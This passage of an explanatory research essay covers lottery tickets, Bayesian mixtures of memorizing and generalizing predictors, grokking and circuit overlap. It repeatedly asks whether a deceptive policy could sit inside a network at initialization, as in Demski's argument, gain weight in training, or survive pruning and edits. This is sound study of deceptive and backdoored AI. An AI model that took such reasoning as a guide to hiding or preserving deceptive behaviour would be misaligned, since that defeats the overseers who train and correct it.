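The original procedure worked less well on deeper networks. At the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets in a 19-layer image network until they raised the rate gradually over the first 10,000 steps. They then found tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights. For a residual network of about 20 layers, the gradual increase did not work at the original learning rate, but it did at a lower one.

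In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) traced the difficulty to the randomness of training. They tested whether networks were stable, meaning that training runs with different random data orders reach solutions connected by a straight line of equally good weights. Pruned subnetworks reached full accuracy only when they were stable. Those trained on handwritten digits were stable from the start, but those from large networks trained on ImageNet became stable only after some early training. The standard remedy is rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead of their original random values.

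In large networks, the useful subnetwork appears only after the full network has trained for a while, which weakens the idea that the ticket was there from the beginning. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes the reasons the pruning procedure works as still "elusive". A 2026 study, *Iterative Magnitude Pruning Reduces Weight-Space Coupling*, found that repeated pruning lowers a measure of how strongly the weights depend on one another. Smaller unpruned networks did not account for the effect. Pruning therefore seems to change how the weights work together, so a ticket's independence after pruning is not good evidence that it was independent inside the full network.

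The mask also depends on what the full network has learned. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 67. The networks memorized the training examples long before they could answer new ones. The researchers took masks at different points in training and applied each to the original starting weights. Tickets from the first 25,000 epochs never fully learned to answer new examples, but later tickets did. The starting weights were the same, so the improvement must have come from information that training had put into the mask.

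### Useful subnetworks without training

A stronger version of the lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large random network contains subnetworks that perform well without any change to their weights. Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) found such subnetworks with an algorithm called edge-popup. It gives every weight a score, runs the network with only the highest-scoring weights, and uses the training data to adjust the scores while the weights stay fixed. Minegishi and colleagues used the same algorithm to turn a network that had only memorized its training examples into one that answered new ones correctly, without changing its weights.

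A commenter on *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a forum post by alignment researcher John Wentworth, cited an earlier result in which choosing a mask (which connections to keep) without training the weights gave about 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Wentworth replied that much of the performance in such results comes from the pruning. At the start, a neuron in the eventual subnetwork also receives signals through many connections that the mask will remove, so it does not yet respond to, say, dogs. It becomes part of a dog detector only when the mask cuts those connections, so there is no particular reason to expect gradient descent on the intact network to strengthen it.

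### Demski's argument about deception at the start

In his 2021 post, Demski also based his claim about deception before training on some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis. The argument goes as follows:

1. Call the actual training procedure T.
2. A clever enough person could design another procedure, T′, which produces nearly or exactly the same behavior on the examples in T but adds harmful behavior on other examples.
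3. According to lottery-ticket thinking, the subnetwork that allows T′ to work is already in the network when training on T begins.
4. Training on T has no reason to reject this subnetwork, because it performs well on T. There may therefore be a good chance that T produces a network that behaves as if T′ had trained it.

The existence of T′ is the easiest part to accept, since a backdoor attack uses poisoned training examples to make a network behave normally until it encounters a trigger. The third premise depends on which version of the lottery ticket hypothesis is true. In the original version, the network contains a subnetwork that could learn the harmful behavior, while in the strong version it contains one that would produce the behavior after the right pruning. The fourth premise requires more than either version claims, because gradient descent would have to find and strengthen that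 subnetwork without any examples that call for the harmful behavior.

Demski first came up with the argument as an objection to one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because he thought the argument's conclusion was silly. He later became less sure that it was. The conclusion matters for safety proposals that try to keep a network from becoming deceptive during training, since these usually assume that the network isn't deceptive at the start.

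One reply in the discussion was that benign subnetworks might outnumber deceptive ones and determine the network's overall behavior. This is plausible if the network averages their outputs, but much less so if a rare input can give one subnetwork control. The reply also does not explain why the deceptive share would shrink, because both kinds fit T equally well.

The same commenter suggested that T′ might create the deception, much as brainwashing might make an ordinary person become violent on hearing a codeword. The person already contains a "ticket" for this only in the sense that the whole person is the ticket, and without the brainwashing they would hear the codeword and do nothing. Demski agreed that this reply fits the original lottery ticket hypothesis and would remove the concern. The experiments also favor it, since tickets change a great deal in training and the masks depend on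 what the full network has learned.

Another commenter doubted that a slight tendency toward deception would grow, because a deceptive policy has to be fairly competent before its deception improves its training score. While the policy is still bad at deceiving, gradient descent can probably find small changes that reduce the error without making the network more deceptive. Demski accepted this as a possible answer but said it depends on the training method. Anyone who relies on it has to show that their method starts below the dangerous level.

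### Tickets as small changes to the starting weights

Wentworth proposed a different set of tickets in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. He drew on research suggesting that the weights of very large networks move only slightly during training. If θ₀ stands for the starting weights and Δθ for a small change to them, the network's output on input x is approximately

f(x, θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · ∂f/∂θ(x, θ₀)

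The last term multiplies each weight's change by how sensitive the output is to that weight. Every choice of Δθ gives a different function, and these functions are the new lottery tickets. On this account, training discards the tickets that do not fit the data and in effect picks one of the others at random.

Demski noted in the discussion that this version is less reassuring for his argument than the original. If a deceptive function is among the tickets and fits the training data, the data provide no evidence against it. How often training would produce such a function then depends on how common they are among the functions that fit, and neither post estimates this.

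The equation gives the mixture picture a literal meaning, but not a useful one. If an honest function and a deceptive function are both among the tickets and both fit the data exactly, every weighted average of the two is also a ticket that fits. But the trained function can be split into weighted averages in infinitely many ways, so the deceptive function has no unique weight.

Commenters noted that models built on this approximation usually do somewhat worse than the original networks, even on problems that are not especially hard. The approximation also cannot explain how networks learn new features, because in the limit where the equation is exact, the functions computed by individual neurons do not change during training. A policy that has to recognize when it is in training would probably depend on such learned features.

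### Why containing a deceptive subnetwork means little

Theorists have proved that a random network only moderately larger than a given target network will very probably contain a subnetwork that approximates it. In this sense, the same random network contains an honest policy, a deceptive one, and many that produce nonsense. Wentworth illustrates this with a network that has several connections between every pair of neurons, with strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. An engineer could build any circuit with that number of neurons by keeping the right connections. It would be odd to say the network contained anything useful before the engineer chose which connections to keep.

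The choice of which weights to keep can carry a lot of information. Frankle and Carbin's digit network has 266,000 weights, and there are about 2^60,000 ways to keep 3.6% of them, so specifying one particular mask takes roughly 60,000 bits. Many masks may work equally well, which would lower that number, but some process still has to pick one of them. For a deceptive policy, that process would have to select for deception or something closely tied to it.

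Demski's worry would be much more serious if a deceptive subnetwork were already running as a unit inside the intact starting network, because small weight changes could then strengthen it. Wentworth thinks this is plausible for very simple circuits, such as edge detectors, but implausible even for a reliable dog detector. A deceptive policy would be far more complicated to find in random weights, because it would have to represent its goal, its training and the difference between training and later use.

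## Small transformers that act like a weighted average of two predictors

The strongest behavioral evidence for the mixture picture comes from small transformers that learn many simple tasks at once. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) modeled the outputs of such networks as a weighted average of two complete predictors, without looking inside the networks. The average matched the outputs closely through most of training, and its weights changed roughly as a version of Bayes' rule would predict.

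### The memorizing and generalizing predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues studied in-context learning, a network's ability to adapt its predictions to the data in its input without changing its weights. In the simplest of their three settings, they generated D random urns, each with its own mix of ball types. Each training sequence was a series of balls drawn from one of these urns, and the transformer had to predict the next ball. D ranged from 4 to 4,096.

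This task has two ideal strategies. The memorizing predictor, M, assumes that the balls come from one of the D training urns. It uses Bayes' rule to compute each urn's probability, then averages the urns' ball frequencies, weighted by those probabilities. The generalizing predictor, G, assumes only that the urn came from the same random process as the training urns. Here, that means counting the balls of each type so far, adding one to every count, and converting the counts to proportions.

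Suppose there are two colors and two training urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%. A new urn produces 60 red balls in 100 draws. The first training urn is about a trillion times more likely than the second to produce this sequence, so M predicts red with probability 0.80. G predicts 61/102, or about 0.60. M is better on urns from training, since it only has to identify which one produced the draws, while G is better on new urns.

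In the second setting, linear regression, each task is a hidden set of coefficients that turns inputs into noisy outputs. M averages over the D sets of coefficients from training, while G estimates new coefficients from the examples in the sequence. In the third, classification, the transformer receives items with yes-or-no labels and must label a noisy copy of one of them. M uses the labels of the training items, and G copies the label of the most similar item in the sequence.

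In all three settings, transformers trained on few tasks ended up close to M, and those trained on many tasks stayed close to G. With an intermediate number of tasks, they first behaved like G and later like M, and so became worse at new tasks. (In grokking, a network memorizes first and generalizes much later.)

### How the formula sets the weights

Wurgaft and colleagues model the transformer's prediction h as

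h = p(M)M + p(G)G

where the two weights add up to one. They take the weights from Bayes' rule, which gives the odds on M after training:

P(M | data) / P(G | data) = [P(data | M) / P(data | G)] × [P(M) / P(G)]

The first factor on the right compares how well the two predictors explain the training data. A predictor's loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Over n examples, the logarithm of the first factor is therefore nΔL, where ΔL is G's average loss minus M's. ΔL is usually positive because M fits the training tasks better.

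Gradient descent learns less from each example than Bayes' rule would. A network's loss typically approaches its final value as a power law, with the excess after N training steps proportional to 1/Nᵅ. The sum of these excesses over N steps is roughly proportional to N¹⁻ᵅ, so Wurgaft and colleagues replace n with γN¹⁻ᵅ, where γ is a constant. This replacement is an unproven modeling assumption about gradient descent.

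The second factor gives simpler predictors more weight. A predictor's prior probability is proportional to 2 to the power −Kᵝ, where K is the length of the shortest program that implements it and β adjusts how strongly complexity counts. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the researchers compressed each predictor's code and the data it stores with four standard compressors and used the smallest result as their estimate. M has to store every training task, so it generally becomes more complex as D grows, while G does not.

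Taking the logarithm of the odds gives

η = γN¹⁻ᵅΔL − ΔKᵝ

where ΔKᵝ is shorthand for ln 2 × [K(M)ᵝ − K(G)ᵝ]. The first term is the evidence for M from its lower training loss, which grows with training. The second is the penalty for M's extra complexity, which does not depend on the amount of training. M's weight is 1/(1 + e^−η).

Suppose the complexity term is 10, α is 0.5, and the loss term has reached 3.1 after 10,000 training steps. Then η is −6.9 and M has a weight of about 0.001. With α at 0.5, the loss term grows with the square root of the number of steps:

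| Training steps | Loss term | η | Weight of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 | −6.9 | 0.001 |
| 40,000 | 6.2 | −3.8 | 0.02 |
| 104,000 | 10.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 160,000 | 12.4 | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| 250,000 | 15.5 | 5.5 | 0.996 |

So a predictor that starts with a thousandth of the weight can end up with nearly all of it if its training loss is lower. If the formula applied to an honest and a deceptive policy, the deceptive one would eventually gain nearly all the weight if its training loss were even slightly lower. If the two behaved identically in training, ΔL would be zero and η would stay at −ΔKᵝ, as with Cohen and colleagues' twin programs.

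### How well the formula fits

For each combination of settings, such as sequence length and network width, Wurgaft and colleagues trained 11 networks with different numbers of tasks. This gave them a map of how behavior depended on N and D. They fitted the three parameters, α, β and γ, to 80% of the points and kept the other 20% for testing. Across 72 maps, the formula's predictions matched the transformers' outputs with a mean R² of 0.97 in linear regression (1 would be a perfect match), a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification, and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. An earlier method that fits a separate mixing weight at every point would need more than 900 numbers for many of these maps.

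The researchers also measured directly whether each transformer's outputs were closer to M's or to G's. This measure correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with the weight the formula gave M, although they had not fitted the formula to these measurements. The formula also predicts that the switch from G to M takes disproportionately longer as the number of tasks grows. This was true in the urn experiments, although the two longest runs deviated from the predicted times.

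The fit is impressive for so few parameters, but it is better evidence about how the weight changes than about whether the output is a mixture. The formula does not apply at the start of training, when it would imply that an untrained network generalizes perfectly, so Wurgaft and colleagues applied it only once a transformer's outputs were close to some average of M and G.

Another limitation is that the switch from one predictor to the other is sharp. At most points on a map, either M or G has nearly all the weight, so the fit mainly tests whether the formula puts the boundary in the right place. It is only weak evidence that a predictor with a weight of 0.001 still contributes a thousandth of the output. In the urn example, such a contribution from M would raise the probability of red by only 0.0002.

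Even with equal weights, it can be hard to tell what kind of average a network computes. In the same example, averaging the two probabilities gives 0.70, while averaging their log-odds gives 0.71. The two averages differ much more when the predictions are far apart, as those of an honest policy and a deceptive policy might be.

In three classification conditions, the researchers multiplied the estimated size of G's code by five because the formula had underestimated how strongly the transformers favored memorizing a few items. When they kept the learning rate constant, some transformers stopped before reaching M, although the formula predicts they eventually would. The researchers also used toy tasks with only two main candidates. They fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks, whereas a deceptive policy would differ from an honest one mostly on inputs unlike those in training.

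### Weights that change within a sequence

In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the weights on M and G stop changing when training ends, whereas a full Bayesian learner would keep updating them as it read a new sequence.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested this kind of updating with three families of random processes. They trained transformers on an equal mix of the families, without revealing which one had produced each sequence, and compared them with the ideal Bayesian mixture, which starts with equal weights on the families and updates them after every token. On new sequences, the four-layer transformers' predictions after four tokens were on average within 0.0052 bits of the ideal in one training run and 0.0025 bits in the other. Two-layer transformers were about 0.02 bits away.

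This extends the evidence to three hypotheses and to weights that depend on the current input. But Feder and Urbanke compared only outputs, so their result does not show that the transformers contain three separate predictors or a stored weight for each.

### Two strategies that share a layer

Researchers have to intervene on a network's parts to find out whether rival strategies are separate inside it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using a two-layer transformer that labels handwritten characters. Its layers consist only of attention heads, which copy information from one token to another. Each input contains two labeled characters, then an unlabeled one from the same class as one of them. There are 12,800 classes, and each keeps the same label throughout training.

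The network can solve this task in two ways. It can find the matching character in the input and copy its label, which is in-context learning. Or it can use the character's usual label, stored in its weights, to choose between the two labels in the input. Singh and colleagues call the second strategy "context-constrained in-weights learning". To tell the strategies apart, they swapped the two labels in the input. The first strategy then gives the swapped label, and the second gives the label from training.

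The network began with in-context learning and later switched to the stored labels. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it had both strategies to some degree. If someone had fitted a weighted average to its answers, the weight would probably have moved smoothly from in-context learning to the stored labels.

The two strategies used the same second layer, whose heads found the right label in the input and copied it to the output. The first layer determined which label that was. During in-context learning, the first layer's heads attended to the previous token, so each label carried information about the character before it. Later they attended to the label itself, and Singh and colleagues suspect that they then turned each label into a typical representation of its class.

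Three interventions support this account:

- The researchers took networks from different points in training and replaced their second layers with the one from the end of training. Apart from the earliest networks, their behavior hardly changed, so even the networks that relied on in-context learning could use a second layer from a network that no longer did. When the researchers instead froze the first layer at some point in training, the network's behavior stopped changing from that point on.

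- They removed the first layer's contribution to the signals by which second-layer heads choose a token (the keys). Accuracy on a test of the stored-label strategy fell from 98.7% to 57.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing its contribution to the content that the heads copy (the values) reduced accuracy to 59.3%.

- They trained new networks on data that only in-context learning could solve. Networks that started from scratch made little progress, but those that received the finished network's second layer learned quickly. Second layers from a network that had trained only on the stored-label task also worked if they came from the middle of its training, but not if they came from the beginning or the end.

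The two strategies therefore help each other by building a shared second layer and compete for control of the first. Singh and colleagues call this "strategy coopetition" and reproduce it in a small mathematical model. In the model, a, b, c and d are vectors that gradient descent adjusts. One strategy needs a, b and c to reach their target values, and the other needs d, b and c. If E₁ and E₂ are the errors of the two strategies, the training loss is

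(E₁ + μ)E₂ + κ‖a ⊗ d‖²

The last term penalizes the network for having large values in both a and d. The constant μ makes the second strategy better in the long run, because the first term reaches zero only when E₂ does. But the researchers gave d more entries than a, so d takes longer to learn. The first strategy therefore appears early and fades once d has developed, while b and c stay in use.

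The model also suggests that in-context learning would persist if the other strategy had no long-run advantage. Singh and colleagues tested this by using the same image for the unlabeled character and its match in the input, and in-context learning persisted.

In this network, deleting the second layer to remove one strategy would also remove the other, so the strategies are entangled even though their behavior is easy to tell apart.

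### Four algorithms and their mechanisms

Other networks use more distinct mechanisms. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten possible states, and the number of chains in training varied. Depending on this number and on the length of training, the transformers used one of four algorithms:

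| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| **Generalizing** | Predicts states in proportion to how often they have occurred | Predicts what has usually followed the current state in this sequence |
| **Memorizing** | Recognizes a training chain by its state frequencies and uses its stored probabilities | Recognizes a training chain by its pairs of states and uses its stored probabilities |

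Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit behind each algorithm by treating the network as a set of connected blocks and ablating one connection at a time. This produced four sparse circuits. Networks restricted to slightly modified versions of these circuits kept much of their performance.

Of the two algorithms that use pairs of states, the generalizing one relied on an induction head, a two-layer circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what came next. The memorizing one turned each pair of neighboring states into a vector and averaged these over the sequence. The average, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector, identified the chain, and a later block used it to make the prediction. When they replaced the task vector from chain A with one from chain B, the network predicted as if the sequence had come from B.

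This comes closer than the character experiment to two separate hypotheses with a switch between them. But both algorithms use the first attention layer to attend to the previous state, and both depend on the second. The generalizing algorithm requires the second layer to focus on a few matching positions, while the memorizing one requires it to spread attention across the whole sequence, so a single attention pattern cannot fully support both. The researchers also traced each circuit in a network where its algorithm was dominant, which does not show that two complete circuits can work side by side.

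Gibson and colleagues explain the competition between a generalizing and a memorizing circuit with a mixture equation:

π ≈ θπₐ + (1 − θ)π_b

Here π is the network's prediction, πₐ and π_b are the predictions of the two circuits, and θ is the weight on the first. Gradient descent raises θ when the first circuit gives the correct next state a higher probability than the second does, which resembles Bayes' rule. But the second circuit's gradient is also multiplied by 1 − θ, so it learns more slowly as its weight falls. A circuit that gains weight early can therefore stay dominant even if the other would have become the better predictor. In a Bayesian mixture, the hypotheses are fixed, so their weights don't affect how well they predict.

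They tested this explanation with two interventions. A transformer normally needed at least about 94 training chains to develop the generalizing circuit based on pairs. When they slowed the training of that circuit, this threshold roughly doubled, although the data and the network's design were the same. When they sped up memorization by telling the network which chain each sequence came from, the threshold rose about tenfold. Which circuit prevails therefore depends on how quickly each one learns as well as how well it eventually predicts. Fitting the parameters in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could perhaps account for some of this effect, but the parameters would then partly measure ease of training instead of evidence.

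The experiments also showed that the memorizing mechanism can generalize. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network that could form task vectors but had no induction head. With many training chains and a large enough task vector, its predictions came close to those of G, the ideal generalizing predictor. Two different mechanisms can therefore produce nearly the same behavior, so a network that behaves like G need not contain any particular circuit for G.

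### Averages without stored parts

A network can match a Bayesian average over more hypotheses than it could store individually. For example, the generalizing urn predictor mathematically averages over infinitely many possible urns, but its predictions can be computed just by counting balls and adding one to each count.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained a transformer on sequences that each used a new random code matching 20 inputs with 20 different outputs. The transformer saw some of the pairs and had to predict the output for another input. Each of the 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) possible codes is a hypothesis, and the transformer had only 2.67 million weights. Its predictions for new inputs were still very close to the exact Bayesian average, with a mean divergence of about 0.0008 nats.

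The transformer could not have stored a separate predictor for every code. It only needed to track which outputs had appeared, because averaging over all the codes that fit the pairs so far gives every unused output the same probability. Agarwal and colleagues state that their result concerns the function the transformer computes, not a Bayesian posterior over its weights.

A close match between a network's outputs and a weighted average therefore does not show how the network stores the parts of that average. M and G are only two predictors, so a network might have room to store them separately, but it might also build them from shared layers, as the character-labeling network did with its two strategies. To find out, researchers would have to intervene similarly on the networks trained by Wurgaft and colleagues, who leave this to future work.

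## Grokking and BERT: rival subnetworks or a shared core

Two studies looked inside networks for rival solutions to a single task and reached opposite conclusions. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) found two largely distinct subnetworks in a small network that had learned an artificial puzzle. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) found that a language model's better and worse solutions relied on the same few parts.

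### A parity puzzle

Merrill and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network gets every training example right while still guessing on new ones, and then, after much more training, quickly becomes accurate on the new ones too. Most of the evidence comes from small networks that learn arithmetic or logic, and the effect is sensitive to the setup. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), for example, the range of model sizes that consistently grok narrows as the arithmetic problem gets larger.

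In the puzzle, each input is a string of 40 numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the numbers at three fixed positions. The network had to learn those positions from 1,000 examples. It had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and gave the sign of their weighted sum as its answer. Training included weight decay, a penalty that pushes all weights toward zero.

To find the neurons that determined the answers, Merrill and colleagues ranked them by the size of their incoming weights. They removed those with the smallest weights first and kept the fewest neurons that still gave the same answers as the whole network. The number of neurons kept fell by orders of magnitude when the network began to generalize. In five training runs, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Eight neurons are enough to give each combination of three signs its own detector, and a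 shortcut needs only six, so the networks may have learned one of these two methods.

The researchers then traced the final six or eight neurons back through training. Until shortly before the transition, these neurons had a weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) similar to that of the others. Their norm then grew rapidly while the other neurons' norms decayed. After the transition, these neurons alone reproduced the network's predictions on new inputs, and the remaining neurons no longer did.

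This is good evidence for a separable solution, but the neurons that eventually dominated were largely inactive during the first phase. The early solution was also more than a list of memorized answers. In a related experiment on addition, a small transformer could solve some new problems before it grokked, about as many as it could get by swapping the two numbers in problems from training, so it had apparently learned that their order doesn't matter.

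### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason one solution replaces the other. They use "circuit" for a mechanism that turns inputs into logits, and call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. A network that already answers every training example correctly can still lower its loss by raising the correct logits, but this usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Gradient descent therefore shifts weight norm toward the more efficient circuit. Grokking occurs if the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn.

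They illustrated this with two fixed lookup tables, a generalizing one, G, and a memorizing one, M. Both are right on the training examples, but only G is right on new ones. The model's logits are

o(x) = w_G o_G(x) + w_M o_M(x)

and gradient descent adjusts the two weights. A table with weight w uses a weight norm of w^(1/κ)P, where P is its norm at w = 1 and κ plays the role of the number of layers. Suppose M needs twice as much norm as G at w = 1. If κ is 1, the weight-decay penalty for a given total logit is lowest when G has four times the weight of M, so M survives in a minor role. If κ is 2 or more, the penalty is lowest when G has all the weight.

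These weights change relative to each other because one circuit needs less norm than the other, whereas the weights of two Bayesian hypotheses that fit the data equally well stay in the same ratio. This could protect against a deceptive policy if deception needs more norm than honesty, but it would help the deceptive policy if honesty needs more.

The theory also predicts a critical training-set size at which memorizing and generalizing circuits are equally efficient. A memorizing circuit has to store every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while a generalizing circuit does not. Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers that add numbers modulo 113. When they continued training a network that had already grokked on a small enough subset of its data, its accuracy on new problems fell from 100% to nearly zero. As the theory predicts, the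 size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

Near the critical size, a network might keep both circuits. Of 200 runs, at least six ended with clear partial generalization, one of them with 83% accuracy on new problems. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the partly generalizing runs would have generalized fully with more training, so lasting mixtures of the two circuits may be rare.

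The account is incomplete, since grokking can also happen without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues think gradient descent may similarly favor efficient circuits. The total norm is not the whole explanation either. When Minegishi and colleagues scaled down a full network's starting weights to match the norm of a winning ticket, the network still generalized much later than the ticket did. Varma and colleagues add that realistic models probably contain many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds, rather than two distinct groups.

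### Nine attention heads in BERT

Bhaskar and colleagues took BERT, an early Google language model already trained on a large amount of text, and trained it further to judge whether one sentence implies another. The crude rule of answering yes whenever two sentences share most of their words does well on ordinary examples, but it fails on a test set called HANS, which includes pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples leveled off early, while its accuracy on HANS started to rise much later, which looks a lot like grokking.

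If BERT switched between rival subnetworks, those subnetworks should share few parts. BERT's effective size, the size of the smallest subnetwork that comes within 3% of the full model's accuracy, should also shrink as BERT generalizes.

To check this, the researchers gave every attention head and every feed-forward layer an on-off switch. They used gradient descent to find settings that turned off a chosen share of the parts while keeping the outputs close to those of the full model. A part that was off produced its average output instead of zero. They repeated the search with 12 random seeds.

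With half the parts turned off, all 12 subnetworks were within about 3% of the full model on ordinary examples. But on sentences such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply that the actor ran, their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, compared with 33.0% for the full model. The subnetworks had different strengths. The one that scored 50.2% on these sentences scored 19.5% on pairs with subject and object swapped, while another scored 18.0% on the first test and 41.4% on the second. With 70% of the parts turned off, nearly all the subnetworks followed the crude rule.

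Nine of BERT's 144 attention heads appeared in all 12 subnetworks. If each subnetwork had independently kept a random 30% of the heads, the expected number in all 12 would be 144 × 0.3¹², or about 0.00008. The same nine heads were already in the subnetworks from just before BERT began to generalize. BERT's effective size on the hard examples then rose steeply instead of falling.

Bhaskar and colleagues called these nine heads the heuristic core. Four of them link words that occur in both sentences, so one might expect BERT to do better on the hard examples without them. The researchers removed core heads from the full model and measured its accuracy:

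| Heads removed | Ordinary examples | Subject and object swapped | "If" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 33.5% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 41.1% |
| Three core heads from layers 2–4 | 80.4% | 3.6% | 20.1% |

Removing some of the later core heads helped with the "if" sentences. But the early core heads were essential for the swapped pairs, even though they seem to implement the crude rule. BERT apparently learned to detect shared words first and later added heads that use this information to make finer distinctions. Bhaskar and colleagues found broadly similar results in two other language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

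### Why the two results differ

The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Memorized answers don't help with multiplying three numbers, so the parity network would have gained little by keeping its first solution. But a network has to match two words up before it can detect that they have swapped roles, and BERT already had heads that did this matching.

The parity network also had only one hidden layer, so no neuron could use another neuron's output. Even if the early solution had been useful, a later one could not have been built on top of it, as BERT's was. BERT has 12 layers and started from pretrained weights. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained it to recognize paraphrased questions, five of the eight heads in that task's core were also in the earlier task's core, which suggests that both tasks reused heads from pretraining.

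Strategies within a network may share parts even when they don't have to. Singh and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer could learn the stored-label strategy, but in their two-layer network that strategy relied on the same layer as in-context learning. An honest and a deceptive policy would need much of the same knowledge, so they seem more likely to share a core, as in BERT, than to form rival subnetworks, as in the parity puzzle.

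### Whether pruning creates what it finds

All of these subnetworks came from pruning, which can build a solution instead of finding one, as it does with strong lottery tickets. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) proves this for large random networks, and *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proves it for transformers. So the 92% accuracy on new problems that Minegishi and colleagues got by pruning a memorizing network cannot alone show whether the network already contained the solution.

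The risk is greater when the mask allows many choices and the search uses the behavior it is supposed to find. Merrill and colleagues' method is fairly safe in both respects, because it uses a fixed ranking of neurons and varies only the stopping point. Bhaskar and colleagues removed whole heads and layers for this reason, and did not use the hard examples in the search. Even so, one of their subnetworks scored 50.2% where the full model scored 33.0%, so pruning changed the behavior. The 12 subnetworks should not be treated as 12 policies that BERT already contained.

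*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), which has the most careful controls, describes small transformers that learned to turn statements into questions. Two rules fit all the training examples: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary. They give different results for sentences like "The dog that does swim doesn't bark". Partway through training, one network followed the main-clause rule on 30% of such sentences. Pruning its attention heads using 100 of these sentences produced a subnetwork that always followed the rule, while pruning to work against the rule produced one that never did but was still perfect on sentences like those in training. Both kinds of subnetwork could usually be found through the rest of training, even as the full network moved toward the main-clause rule.

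The same pruning failed on random networks. It also failed to find the first-auxiliary rule in a network whose training data included 10,000 examples that contradicted that rule, even after a search over 128 pruning settings. The mask had only 48 on-off choices, which is very few for encoding a grammatical rule from scratch but may be enough to disconnect parts of the network that normally work together.

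This is a worrying precedent for deceptive policies. The training data did not distinguish between two rules, and both could be recovered from the trained network, even though the weaker one barely showed in the full network's behavior. But the masks covered only attention heads, so the two subnetworks may have shared much of the rest of the network.

### Larger language models

Bhaskar and colleagues warned that models with 7 billion or more weights might generalize differently. Later work on models of that size has mostly found shared parts, along with some that are easier to separate. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) pruned CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, to 0.04% of its internal connections, once for prompts that gave examples of a task and once for prompts that gave instructions. Each resulting circuit also worked well on the other type of prompt, and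 62.7% of the smaller circuit's connections were also in the larger one.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a 7-billion-weight model that sends each token through a few of many parallel blocks. The model's loss leveled off at different times for different groups of training text, and its scores on related tests improved later, after delays that varied by group, so there was no single transition. Meanwhile, the routes that different texts took through the blocks became more alike. This looks more like the growth of shared computation than the replacement of one subnetwork by a rival.

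Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, pointed out that Li and colleagues had fine-tuned the model before testing it, so the delays may not come from the original training alone. Their own models were much smaller, with 35 to 130 million weights. They compared accuracy on test sentences whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text with accuracy on sentences whose phrase had not. For five of the six grammatical patterns that met their criteria, accuracy took longer to reach 80% on the unseen phrases. After this delay, the model's internal distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences was spread over more dimensions. This loosely resembles the growth in BERT's effective size, but Muckatira and colleagues did not isolate any subnetworks.

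*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) shows the clearest separation. It splits weight matrices in OLMo-2 7B into directions and ranks them by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends when the weights move in a given direction. A direction that many inputs use has high average curvature, while one that matters only for a single memorized passage has low average curvature because it doesn't affect most inputs.

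Removing low-curvature directions from three layers reduced exact recitation of memorized training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. The model kept 95–106% of its original scores on logical reasoning, but only 74–86% on recalling facts and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same correct steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It mostly retained its recall of common facts, but its accuracy in naming companies' chief executives, one of the rarest kinds of fact, fell by 78%.

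Recitation is therefore largely separable from logical reasoning in this model, but entangled with arithmetic and the recall of rare facts. An edit like this might remove a memorized response to a rare trigger, but it would be much less likely to remove a deceptive policy that relies on the same general reasoning as the rest of the model's behavior.

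## Superposition: how networks store what they rarely use

When Merullo and colleagues removed the weight directions that a language model used to recite memorized passages, the model also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling rare facts. This overlap may be due to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting features share directions.

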